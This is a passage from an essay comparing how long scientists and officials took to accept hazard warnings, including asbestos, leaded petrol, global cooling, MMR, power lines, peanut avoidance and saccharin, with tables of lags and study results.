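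A survey this short depends entirely on its one statement. According to Coda Story, Vickers asked colleagues about the colour of grass in an earlier trial, expecting a consensus, but they argued about whether colour belongs to the grass or to the person looking at it. The data were almost worthless. A statement about a hazard could fail in the same way if it bundled several claims together.

The invitations also go to scientists in general, most of whom have never studied the question. Their agreement shows that a claim is accepted well beyond the specialists who first made it. On a new hazard, many of them would be relying mainly on what those specialists had told them.

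## How long did agreement take when the hazard was real?

The lag between a warning and official acceptance depends heavily on which event counts as the warning. Acceptance came 14 years after the earliest warning for ozone loss and 105 years after the earliest for climate change. If we start instead from the latest defensible date for the first serious warning, the lag was 3 years for ozone loss and 22 for climate change.

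### A sample of late responses

The main comparative source is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), along with a 2001 volume of the same name. For the 2001 volume, the agency, which supplies the EU and its member governments with environmental information, commissioned 14 histories of hazards. It asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, what governments then did, what that cost and what others could learn from it.

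The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* to the 2001 volume says the editors chose well-known hazards whose effects scientists already understood. All 14 were "false negatives", which governments had considered harmless until evidence of harm emerged. Many chapter authors had taken part in the events. Joe Farman, who discovered the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on ozone, and Morris Greenberg, co-author of the asbestos chapter, had helped set up the first register of an asbestos cancer. The editors also invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but found none they considered suitable.

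According to the European Environment Agency's *Introduction* (2013), the second volume's editors took advice from an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. The volume added tobacco, climate change, leaded petrol and a review of supposed false alarms.

The agency's cases are therefore mostly real hazards to which governments responded late. They also focus more on when governments acted than on when scientists agreed, and the two dates can be far apart. General Motors announced in 1970 that its new cars would need unleaded petrol because lead ruins catalytic converters, not to protect children's health. The date of the US phase-out also varies between accounts. *Ethyl lead gas history* has leaded petrol off the market by 1986, while Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind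 give way'*, put the complete phase-out in 1995. The lags below therefore end with an official finding rather than a ban.

### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. Under a microscope the particles were sharp and jagged, like glass. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, note that nobody refuted her report or acted on it.

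The next year a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw an asbestos worker with lung disease who told him that the nine others in his workroom had all died at about thirty. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories were now controlling the dust. The inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease, and nobody checked the man's account of the nine deaths. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

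In 1924 the *British Medical Journal* published a pathologist's account of the death of Nellie Kershaw, who had worked in a Rochdale asbestos factory. The pathologist was W. E. Cooke. After more cases, the British government ordered a study of 363 workers. The study found in 1930 that 66% of those employed for at least twenty years had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, compared with none of those employed for less than four. These figures were probably too low, because the study left out anyone who had become too ill to work.

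The link between asbestos and cancer was discovered separately. Doctors began to report lung cancer in asbestos workers in 1935, and in 1955 Richard Doll found that long-serving workers in Rochdale had ten times the expected risk. By 1986 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, had concluded that all three main types of asbestos cause cancer.

Agreement came much faster on mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. In 1960 researchers in South Africa traced earlier contact with asbestos in 45 of 47 cases. According to Gee and Greenberg, most experts accepted by 1964 that asbestos was the cause. The table below omits mesothelioma because this is their judgement rather than an official finding.

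### Leaded petrol

Oil companies began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. In 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect in busy streets and be a "serious menace to the public health". After about a dozen workers died at the plants that made the additive, the Surgeon General called a one-day conference in May 1925. At the conference, Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before anyone noticed.

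A committee of scientists then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found "no good grounds" for a ban on leaded petrol, but warned that longer exposure might still be harmful and asked for the research to continue. The Public Health Service never did that research. In 1930 a British committee also cleared the fuel, even for police officers directing traffic.

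For the next few decades, the official reviews were reassuring and showed no division among experts. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson challenged that reassurance by showing that people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. In December 1977 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that lead in air and dust was a significant source of exposure, and that lead could damage the brain without obvious symptoms.

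British reviewers took longer. In 1980 a government working party said it could reach no clear conclusion about whether small amounts of lead affected children's intelligence. In 1988 a Medical Research Council group found the evidence consistent with a small negative effect, but would not call exposure at the time "definitely harmful". According to Needleman and Gee, the government had asked the group whether the evidence proved obvious harm, a much higher standard than whether harm was likely.

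### How the starting date changes the lag

The early start in the table is the first published warning or scientific account of the danger. The late start is the first evidence official reviewers would have found hard to dismiss. For tobacco, the early start is a small study in which Franz Hermann Müller, a doctor in Cologne, compared the smoking habits of lung cancer patients and healthy men. Asbestos has two rows, one for lung scarring and one for cancer, because these were separate claims.

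| Claim | Early start | Late start | Official acceptance | Lag in years | Sources for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking causes lung cancer | 1939 | 1950 | 1964 | 14–25 | Müller; Doll and Hill; Surgeon General's committee |
| CFCs are destroying ozone | 1974 | 1985 | 1988 | 3–14 | Molina and Rowland; Farman and colleagues; Ozone Trends Panel |
| Greenhouse gases caused most recent warming | 1896 | 1979 | 2001 | 22–105 | Arrhenius; Charney panel; IPCC |
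| Asbestos scars the lungs | 1898 | 1924 | 1930 | 6–32 | Gee and Greenberg |
| Asbestos causes lung cancer | 1935 | 1955 | By 1986 | 31–51 at most | Gee and Greenberg |
| Lead from petrol harms the public | 1922 | 1965 | 1977 | 12–55 | Needleman and Gee |

The lag for climate change varies the most with the choice of starting date. Agreement came in 2001, which was 105 years after Arrhenius's 1896 calculation, 63 years after Callendar claimed in 1938 that the world was already warming, and 22 years after the Charney panel's 1979 report. The Charney report is the fairest starting point of the three because neither Arrhenius nor Callendar was warning of a hazard.

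The late start for ozone is the least convincing date in the table. It marks the first measured loss, although the National Academy of Sciences had already accepted Molina and Rowland's basic idea in 1976.

The end dates are also debatable. Using the IPCC's 1995 or 2007 statement instead of its 2001 statement would shorten or lengthen the climate lag by six years. Using the British report of 1988 instead of the EPA's 1977 report would make the lag for leaded petrol 23 to 66 years. The 1930 finding on asbestosis came from two government inspectors rather than a panel of scientists, so it is a weaker certification than the Surgeon General's report. *In conclusion*, the last chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, gives its own dates for when the harm was identified, which are 1951 for lung cancer from smoking and 1906 to 1929 for asbestosis.

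### A rough curve

These lags give the share of the six claims that an official body had accepted after a given number of years:

| Years since the first warning | Counting from early starts | Counting from late starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 of 6 (0%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| 20 | 1 of 6 (17%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| 40 | 3 of 6 (50%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| 60 | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |

On either count, most of these hazards lacked official acceptance ten years after the first warning. Whether most had gained it after twenty years depends almost entirely on the starting date.

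A handful of hand-picked cases can support only a rough curve. Even if the six claims were a random sample of real hazards, a result of 3 out of 6 would be compatible with a true share from about 12% to 88%. Changing a single disputed date can also change the counts. For example, if the lag for leaded petrol ends in 1988, the early count at sixty years falls from five to four and the late count at twenty years falls from four to three.

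The choice of cases distorts the curve in two opposite directions. Every claim in the table eventually won acceptance, so the curve has to reach 100%. Adding real hazards that scientists still haven't recognised would lower it. But histories of late responses include few hazards that scientists and governments recognised quickly. Adding more of those would raise the curve, and nobody knows which group is larger.

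### What made agreement fast or slow

**Delay between exposure and harm.** Lung cancer usually appears 20 to 25 years after someone first breathes asbestos dust, and mesothelioma about 40 years after. Gee and Greenberg call the resulting trap the "latency lacuna". By the time researchers have shown that past dust levels were deadly, factories have become cleaner, and their owners can say the danger is over. Testing that claim takes another few decades. Murray made the claim in 1906, and researchers made it again at a 1964 conference, suggesting that cleaner conditions in Rochdale might have eliminated the hazard completely. Similarly, a health official declared leaded petrol safe in 1925 because 27 months of public use had produced no known poisonings.

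Agreement can be slow even when the harm quickly follows exposure. Cholera develops within hours or days of drinking contaminated water, and in 1854 John Snow traced a London outbreak to a single pump. The Royal College of Physicians still rejected his theory as "untenable", because most scientists believed that cholera spread through the air. Thirty years later, Robert Koch announced that he had found the bacterium.

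**Availability of measurements.** To show that lead was harmful, researchers needed to compare exposed people with people who had absorbed little of it. Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading toxicologist, compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others in the same plant, and found lead in both. He then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village, found lead in them too, and concluded that it was natural and harmless at that level. But the farmers were also contaminated. Patterson could establish the natural level from old Greenland ice only because he had learned to keep stray lead out of his samples while measuring the age of the Earth.

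Ozone researchers already had decades of readings from Halley Bay, but data on asbestos deaths were hard to get. Deane pointed out in 1898 that reliable death rates would be the only convincing proof in less obvious cases, and that inspectors had no practical way to collect them for a single factory. When Irving Selikoff studied American asbestos workers in the 1960s, a company refused to give him its records, so he used a trade union's.

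A decisive observation can bring agreement quickly. The 1987 flights into the Antarctic vortex settled most of the argument about the ozone hole within weeks. In medicine, the decisive observation is often a cluster of cases of a very rare disease. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* describes three chemicals, including vinyl chloride, for which four to seven cases of rare cancers or damaged sperm were enough to bring prompt regulation.

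Experts accepted the link between asbestos and mesothelioma within about four years, but the link with lung cancer took decades. This is partly because extra cases are easier to detect when a cancer is rare. If a factory's workforce would normally have a 10% chance of producing one case of a rare cancer, five cases would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten million such factories. If the same workforce would normally have 50 cases of a common cancer, five extra cases would prove nothing, since chance alone produces 55 or more about a quarter of the time. German authorities accepted the link between asbestos and lung cancer in 1938, when lung cancer was still uncommon. Elsewhere, the growing number of cancers caused by smoking made the effect of asbestos harder to see.

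Lead's effects were less conspicuous. Herbert Needleman, a co-author of the leaded petrol chapter, measured the lead in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children. He reported in 1979 that higher levels were linked to a loss of about five IQ points, which no doctor could have noticed in a single child.

**Number of researchers.** Many independent researchers studied smoking and ozone, but the Ethyl Corporation, which made tetraethyl lead, and General Motors conducted and funded all the research on that compound for about forty years. More researchers probably speed up agreement, but a hazard also attracts more of them once the evidence looks strong, so we cannot tell from these cases how large the effect is.

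**Organised doubt by industry.** The agency puts corporate opposition first in its list of seven barriers to timely action, and reports that companies manufactured doubt about tobacco, lead, asbestos and climate change, among other hazards. Tobacco companies disputed the evidence but could not stop independent researchers from producing it, and official acceptance came 14 years after the studies of 1950. The lead industry controlled the research, and 39 years passed between the 1926 clearance and Patterson's challenge. Asbestos falls between the two. Directors of Turner Brothers, which owned the Rochdale factory, tried to suppress Doll's results in 1955, but he published them.

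These cases suggest that an industry delays scientific agreement more by controlling research than by disputing its results. The comparison is imperfect, because a few lost IQ points are also much harder to detect than lung cancer. Public campaigns of doubt may delay governments more than scientists. According to the agency, governments took more than forty years of research and debate, from the 1940s to the 1980s, to use what scientists knew about smoking to protect the public. The Surgeon General's committee had given its verdict about halfway through that period.

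## Which alarms never won scientific agreement?

Officials eventually accepted the warnings about tobacco, asbestos and the other hazards compared above, so those cases cannot show what happens to a disputed warning when the danger is not real. The best-known candidate for such a warning is the global cooling scare of the 1970s. Few scientists predicted cooling, and no major scientific review endorsed the idea, though critics of climate science describe it as a consensus that turned out to be wrong. Reviewers also never accepted that power lines cause childhood leukaemia or that the MMR vaccine causes autism. After more than forty years, scientists still disagree about nuclear winter, the severe cooling that might follow a nuclear war.

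### Global cooling

The cooling of the mid-twentieth century was real. *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) traces its discovery to the meteorologist J. Murray Mitchell, who combined records from nearly 200 weather stations in 1963. He found that the world had warmed from the 1880s until about 1940 and had cooled since. The public took notice in the early 1970s, when satellites recorded more snow and ice in the northern hemisphere, Asia and North America had harsh winters, and people were already worried about world food supplies. By 1976 researchers had found that the cooling was mostly in the northern hemisphere and that the southern hemisphere had been warming.

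Scientists disagreed about what caused the cooling. At a symposium in Dallas in 1968, the climatologist Reid Bryson showed that dust in the Caucasus had increased along with Russian economic output, and argued that human pollution was responsible. Mitchell, on the same panel, calculated that there was too little pollution to explain the cooling, but he thought the cooling effect of particles might one day outweigh the warming from carbon dioxide.

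In *Science* in 1971, S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider used a simple climate model to compare the effects of carbon dioxide and aerosols, which are fine particles suspended in the air. Carbon dioxide warmed the surface, but each addition had less effect than the one before. Aerosols cooled the surface by reflecting sunlight, and each addition had more effect. Rasool and Schneider calculated that four times as many aerosols could lower the global temperature by as much as 3.5°C, enough to start an ice age if it lasted several years. They wrote that such an increase "cannot be ruled out as a possibility", but did not predict it.

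Critics pointed out errors the following year, and Rasool and Schneider acknowledged some of them. By 1975 Schneider had helped show, using data from volcanic eruptions, that the paper had overestimated the cooling from aerosols and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide. In 1978 James Hansen and colleagues tested a model against the 1963 eruption of Mount Agung in Bali. The model reproduced the size and timing of the brief cooling that followed, and the team concluded that greenhouse warming had become the stronger influence. Rasool and Schneider were wrong about the balance between the two effects but right that aerosols cool the planet. In 1995 the IPCC needed that cooling to reconcile its models with measured temperatures.

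The National Academy of Sciences' 1975 report, *Understanding Climatic Change*, made no forecast. It called for a national research programme because scientists did not know enough about the climate to predict it. Decades later Fred Singer and Dennis Avery wrote that the Academy's experts had shown "hysterical fears" about a "finite possibility" of serious worldwide cooling, though that phrase means only that the chance was greater than zero.

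In 2003, James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, misrepresented another official report. He quoted the National Science Board's 1972 statement that the present warm period "should be drawing to an end", but left out that the Board expected the next glacial age in about 20,000 years and thought human activity might already have put the climate on a different path.

Journalists gave cooling more prominence than scientists did. In 1975 *Newsweek* reported an "almost unanimous" view that the cooling trend would reduce harvests for the rest of the century. Peterson and colleagues point out that none of the four scientists named in the article made a forecast. In 1973 *Science Digest* told readers to brace themselves for another ice age "soon", which it said could mean anything from 200 to 2,000 years. A 1976 book, *The Cooling*, warned of billions of deaths by 2050. Bryson wrote in its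 preface that he could accept very few pages "without questions of accuracy, of precision, or of balance". The *New York Times* ran articles in 1975 on both a possible major cooling and a coming warming trend.

### Counting the papers

To find out what scientists themselves expected, Peterson and colleagues searched the archives of *Nature*, the American Meteorological Society and the journal library JSTOR for papers from 1965 to 1979. They also followed references in those papers and in histories of the field, so repeating the search would not reproduce their list exactly. They kept papers about changes over the coming decades or century, and added a few prestigious reports.

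A paper counted as a warming paper if its authors calculated how much doubled carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and as a cooling paper if they calculated how much human-made aerosols would cool it. It didn't need to contain a forecast, because scientists generally accepted that both carbon dioxide and aerosols were increasing. A paper was neutral if its authors projected no change, discussed both influences without choosing between them, or concluded that nobody knew enough to predict.

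Dividing the list at the end of 1974 gives these counts:

| Period | Cooling | Neutral | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–1974 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| 1975–1979 | 2 | 10 | 31 |
| Total | 7 | 20 | 44 |

Warming papers outnumbered cooling papers by about six to one. By 1983 the warming papers had received 2,043 citations and the cooling papers 325, of which 144 were to Rasool and Schneider's paper. Most of the 24 climatologists in a 1977 poll also leaned towards slight warming.

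The field was more divided at first than the totals suggest. The list includes three cooling papers, six warming papers and one neutral paper published by the end of 1971. A careful reader then would have found a real dispute, but no consensus on cooling.

In 2016 the sceptical blog NoTricksZone listed 285 papers from the 1960s to the 1980s as proof that a cooling consensus had existed. Some of these papers described cooling already measured or doubted that carbon dioxide has much effect, neither of which is a prediction of cooling. *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth* (Kirtley, 2018) defended the original count against such attempts to revive the claim.

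A fairer criticism is that Peterson and colleagues counted papers on carbon dioxide as warming papers even if those papers didn't cover aerosols, so their totals partly reflect which subjects scientists chose to study. But even if all 20 neutral papers were counted as cooling papers, warming papers would still lead by 44 to 27.

### Power lines and childhood leukaemia

In 1979 Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper reported that children in Denver who had died of cancer were more likely than other children to have lived near wiring that carried heavy currents. Such currents produce magnetic fields, and researchers spent the next two decades measuring these fields in children's homes. In 1996 a National Research Council committee concluded that the evidence did not show that the fields were a health hazard.

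*A pooled analysis of magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia* (Ahlbom et al., 2000) then combined the individual records from nine studies. In more than 99% of homes the average field was below 0.4 microtesla, and children there had about the normal risk of leukaemia. At 0.4 microtesla or above, the risk was 2 times as high (confidence interval 1.27 to 3.13).

That doubling rests on 44 children with leukaemia and 62 without. According to *A precautionary public health protection strategy*, three of the nine studies lacked cases, controls or both in the high-exposure group. If the fields caused the extra cases, they would account for about 22 of the 3,247 cases in the analysis, or 0.7%. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified the fields as "possibly carcinogenic" in 2002, a category it uses when the evidence is limited.

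Later research weakened the link without fully explaining it. *Pooled analysis of recent studies on magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia* (2010) combined seven newer studies and found that the odds of leukaemia were 44% higher in fields of 0.3 microtesla or above. The confidence interval ran from a 12% decrease to more than a doubling, so the result was compatible with no effect. *Proximity to overhead power lines and childhood leukaemia* (2018) covered 29,049 children with leukaemia and found no link with calculated magnetic fields. The odds were 33% higher within 50 metres of the highest-voltage lines, but this too was compatible with no effect.

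British researchers found more leukaemia among children born within 600 metres of a high-voltage line, although a line raises the magnetic field noticeably only at much shorter distances. According to *Childhood cancer research in Oxford II*, the excess was significant in the 1960s and 1970s and disappeared in later decades. A direct effect of magnetic fields should not fade over time, so the cause may have been something about the families who lived near the lines. The evidence no longer supports the warning that power lines are an important cause of childhood cancer, but it does not rule out a small effect at the highest exposures.

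### The MMR vaccine and autism

In February 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and 12 colleagues describing 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders. The parents of eight linked the start of the symptoms to the MMR vaccine. The paper had no comparison group and stated that it had not proved a link. But Wakefield told a press conference that children should receive the three vaccines separately.

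Denmark's national health records allowed a much better test. In 2002 researchers compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children in a group of 537,303 born in the 1990s, and found that autism was no more common in those vaccinated. In 2004 the US Institute of Medicine concluded that the evidence favoured rejecting a causal link. *The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's paper in 2010, after Britain's General Medical Council found that he had acted dishonestly.

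Scientists can estimate an upper limit on how much a vaccine might raise the risk of autism, though they cannot prove that it has never caused autism in any child. In a second Danish study, published in 2019 and covering 657,461 children, the vaccinated group had 0.93 times the unvaccinated group's risk of autism, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. An increase of more than about 2% is therefore unlikely.

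Until November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said on its website that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. It then replaced this with the claim that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told the New York Times that he had ordered the change himself. His department had launched an assessment of the causes of autism but had not finished it when the wording changed.

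Much of the new text concerns other vaccines, such as the one against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, for which reviewers in 2012, 2014 and 2021 found too little evidence to decide either way. Officials criticise the MMR studies but acknowledge in CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* that earlier reviews found no association with autism and rated the strength of the evidence as high.

In July 2026 the CDC edited a footnote to win Senator Bill Cassidy's support for its new director, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026). The page kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism", now with a note that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. It also kept the claim that studies had not ruled out a link. A spokeswoman for a coalition of more than 300 autism researchers said the CDC was misrepresenting the evidence. By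 August, Kennedy's own research had produced no evidence of a link, Seitz and Armour reported in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (2026).

The CDC's reversal did not follow any comparable change of mind among researchers. An official statement is good evidence of scientific agreement when it results from a review of the research, as the Surgeon General's did in 1964, but it is poor evidence when a minister can rewrite it.

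### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues warned in *Science* that a nuclear war could darken and freeze much of the planet. Their argument had three steps:

1. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and the fires lift soot high into the atmosphere.
2. Sunlight heats the soot, which rises further, above the weather that would otherwise wash it out.
3. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for months or years.

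They calculated that a war involving several thousand megatons of explosives could lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it could not simulate winds carrying heat from the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Schneider, who had earlier helped correct his own ice age calculation, reported that three-dimensional models showed much milder cooling, closer to autumn than winter. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that large official studies in the 1980s also moderated the most extreme predictions but still expected catastrophic cooling after a war between the superpowers.

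Interest in nuclear winter faded with the end of the Cold War and revived in 2007, when researchers modelled a war between India and Pakistan. They found that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs dropped on cities could cool the world by about 1.25°C, less than a nuclear winter but enough to damage harvests. A war between the United States and Russia, they found, could still cause cooling as severe as the last ice age, even though both arsenals had shrunk. In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from an India–Pakistan war and found that far less soot would reach the stratosphere than in the earlier models.

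Congress asked for a new review in 2021, and the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in 2025. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate the cooling from any particular war. It proposed four scenarios for future studies, from a single detonation to 2,000 warheads, because many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands. It found especially large uncertainties about the fires, including how much of a modern city would burn and how much soot the fires would produce. It also could not say how much of the soot would wash out in rain.

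According to Ross, researchers largely agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet, but disagree about whether a nuclear war would put enough there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross attributes the split partly to institutional interests. The laboratories benefit from a policy that keeps open the option of threatening to strike first, and that threat makes little sense if an attack would ruin the attacker's own harvests. These interests may explain the scientists' views, but they cannot establish how high the soot would rise. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

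### How the alarms resembled real hazards

Official reviewers never endorsed global cooling, the MMR claim or the claim that power lines cause leukaemia, which counts in favour of using consensus as a test. But three famous cases cannot show how often reviewers are right, and some other hazards won official acceptance and later lost it. These three alarms would also have been hard to recognise as false when they began, because qualified researchers raised them all in respected journals, and the cooling scare had a sound mechanism and real measurements behind it.

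The size of the reported effect would not have helped much in judging whether the alarm was right. The reported doubling of leukaemia risk in homes with strong magnetic fields was about as large as the increase in bladder cancer risk among smokers. The Surgeon General's committee did not conclude in 1964 that smoking caused bladder cancer, but later research showed that it does.

Shrinking estimates are not a reliable sign of a false alarm either. Estimates of the leukaemia risk fell as researchers did more studies, but the Academy's estimates of ozone loss also fell, reaching their lowest point a year before Farman and his colleagues reported the Antarctic hole. The critics' motives are no more reliable. Tobacco companies had a financial reason to deny that smoking causes cancer, as vaccine manufacturers did to deny that MMR causes autism, but only the vaccine manufacturers were right.

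How quickly scientists settled these disputes depended largely on whether they could find a good test. Danish health records provided one for MMR within four years, and a volcanic eruption helped to settle the argument over aerosols within seven. But few children live in homes with strong magnetic fields, and scientists cannot burn hundreds of cities to track the soot. Those two disputes have lasted more than forty years, which is better evidence that the claims are hard to test than that they are true or false.

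## Which officially endorsed hazards were later downgraded?

Official bodies have sometimes endorsed a hazard and later weakened or withdrawn the endorsement. Five well-known examples are peanuts in infancy, cholesterol in food, saccharin, coffee and rapid population growth. The bodies had not committed themselves equally firmly in each case:

| Suspected hazard | Kind of endorsement | Endorsed | Downgraded |
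|---|---|---|---|
| Peanuts in infancy | Precautionary advice | 1998 (UK), 2000 (US) | 2008–2009 |
| Cholesterol in food | Dietary advice with a numerical limit | 1968 | 2015 |
| Saccharin | Classified as a possible or likely cause of cancer | 1981 (US), 1987 (international) | 1999–2000 |
| Coffee | Classified as a possible cause of cancer | 1991 | 2016 |
| Rapid population growth | Finding of fact | 1971 | 1986 |

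### Advice to avoid peanuts and cholesterol

In 1998 a working group of the UK's Committee on Toxicity, which advises the government on chemicals in food, issued advice for families with a history of allergic disease. It said mothers "may wish to avoid" peanuts while pregnant or breastfeeding, and should not give them to the child before the age of three. A health minister told Parliament this was "a sensible, precautionary measure".

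According to the Committee on Toxicity's *Annual Report 2008* (2008), the working group found some evidence that babies become sensitive to peanuts in the womb or through breast milk, but considered the data inconclusive. It was also influenced by reports that many children reacted the first time they knowingly ate peanuts, which suggested some earlier exposure.

The American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice in 2000, recommending that children wait until age three to eat peanuts. Kusari, Han and Eichenfield (2018), in *Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity*, explain that this recommendation came from expert consensus rather than clinical evidence. European specialist societies had looked at much the same research a year earlier and advised waiting only until five months. In one study that formed part of the evidence, parents of allergic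 children more often reported giving them peanuts early, but those parents may simply have remembered it better. The Academy reasoned that avoiding peanuts would do little harm because children don't need them.

American pediatricians withdrew their advice to delay peanuts in 2008 because they had no convincing evidence that waiting protected children, and British officials followed in 2009. Avoiding peanuts could still have helped, done nothing or made allergy more likely. One clue that it might raise the risk was that peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as among Israeli children of similar ancestry, who usually started eating peanut snacks at about seven months.

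Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues (2015) tested the question directly in the LEAP trial, reported in *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy*. They recruited 640 British infants aged 4 to 10 months who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both, and excluded those who already reacted strongly to peanut in a skin test. They randomly assigned each infant either to avoid peanuts until the age of five or to eat at least 6 grams of peanut protein a week over three or more meals. Parents knew which group their child was in, but the researchers diagnosed allergy by feeding the children peanut under supervision. If a child seemed likely to react, they also used a placebo, without the family or staff knowing which was which.

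| Skin test at the start | Allergic at five after avoiding peanuts | Allergic at five after eating peanuts |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction (530 infants) | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Small reaction (98 infants) | 35.3% | 10.6% |
| Both groups together | 17.2% | 3.2% |

Eating peanuts therefore prevented about one allergy for every seven high-risk infants. All the children then avoided peanuts for a year, after which 18.6% of the original avoiders were allergic, compared with 4.8% of those who had eaten peanuts. The trial showed that the advice to keep peanuts from high-risk infants had been harmful, but it did not test what mothers should eat.

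In 2017 an American expert panel recommended introducing peanuts in infancy. *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy* (2025) found that the share of young American children diagnosed with peanut allergy fell from 0.79% before the guidance to 0.45% afterwards. The study compared time periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so other changes may have contributed to the fall.

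The advice on cholesterol was based on better evidence. In 1968 the American Heart Association told people to eat less than 300 milligrams of cholesterol a day and no more than three egg yolks a week. A US Senate committee adopted the 300-milligram limit in its 1977 dietary goals. Researchers knew that rabbits fed cholesterol developed diseased arteries, that people with high blood cholesterol had more heart attacks, and that eating cholesterol raised blood cholesterol somewhat.

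The weak point was the size of that last effect. The human liver makes most of the body's cholesterol and usually makes less when people eat more of it. Rabbits, which eat almost no cholesterol in the wild, respond much more strongly to it. In 2013 the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology found too little evidence to say whether eating less cholesterol lowers the harmful kind in the blood. Two years later the scientists advising on the US dietary guidelines wrote that cholesterol was "not considered a nutrient of concern for overconsumption".

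The government dropped the 300-milligram limit but still advised people to eat as little cholesterol as possible within a healthy diet. Whether eating cholesterol is harmful remains unsettled, since Victor Zhong and colleagues reported in 2019 that Americans who ate more of it had somewhat more heart disease. The evidence that high levels of LDL cholesterol in the blood cause heart disease has only grown stronger.

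### Possible causes of cancer

In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin after Canadian researchers found that it caused bladder tumours in rats. The law required a ban on any food additive shown to cause cancer in animals, whatever the risk to people. Congress blocked the ban and instead required a label saying that saccharin had caused cancer in laboratory animals. In 1981 the US National Toxicology Program listed saccharin as "reasonably anticipated to be a human carcinogen". The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) rated it "possibly carcinogenic to humans" in 1987.

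The animal evidence was strong, but the rats had eaten far more saccharin than people did. In the experiments that IARC reviewed, tumours increased among male rats whose diet was 5% or 7.5% saccharin and whose mothers had eaten it too. An adult rat eats about a twentieth of its weight in food each day, so a 5% diet provides about 2,500 milligrams of saccharin per kilogram of body weight a day. People consumed less than 1 milligram per kilogram a day on average.

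Studies of people had already given little support to the warning. IARC's *Saccharin* (1987) describes an American study of 3,010 people with bladder cancer and 5,783 without. Men who used artificial sweeteners had about the same risk as other men (1.0 times), and women who used them had 1.1 times the risk of other women. Both results were compatible with no effect. Some smaller groups, such as women who did not smoke, seemed to have a higher risk, but other studies did not confirm this. IARC therefore rated the human evidence "inadequate" and relied on the evidence from rats.

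Researchers overturned the classification by working out how the tumours formed. High doses of sodium saccharin cause a solid containing calcium phosphate to form in rats' urine. The solid damages the bladder lining, and the cells multiply to repair it, which eventually leads to tumours. IARC's *Saccharin and its salts* (1999) explains that the solid forms only in urine with a certain combination of features, which apparently occurs only in rats. IARC therefore moved saccharin to its "not classifiable" group, meaning the evidence does not support a judgement either way.

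American officials took a little longer. In 1997 an advisory board voted 4 to 3 to keep saccharin on the US list of carcinogens, against the advice of two scientific review committees, Oncology News International's *Panel Says to Keep Saccharin an ‘Anticipated’ Carcinogen* reports. The National Toxicology Program removed it in May 2000. Kenneth Olden, who directed the institute that published the list, called the original listing "a prudent, protective step", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*. A new law ended the warning labels later that year, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept saccharin on its list of hazardous substances until December 2010. Food and drink companies had petitioned for the change seven years earlier, according to KUNC's *saccharin sweet now comes without hazardous baggage* (2010).

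In 1991 IARC called coffee "possibly carcinogenic to the human urinary bladder" because several studies had found slightly more bladder cancer among coffee drinkers. But coffee drinkers also smoked more, and smoking causes bladder cancer. In 2016 a group of 23 scientists reviewed more than a thousand studies, including larger ones that accounted better for smoking, and found no consistent link between coffee and bladder cancer. They moved coffee to the "not classifiable" group and concluded that it might lower the risk of liver cancer. They also classified very hot drinks of any kind as probably carcinogenic, because the heat may injure the gullet.

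If an official body calls something a possible hazard and it turns out to be harmless, that does not show the body was wrong, just as a dry day does not show that a forecast of a 20% chance of rain was wrong. The body would be at fault only if the hazards it called "possible" turned out to be real much more or less often than the word implies.

### Population growth and the Himalayan glaciers

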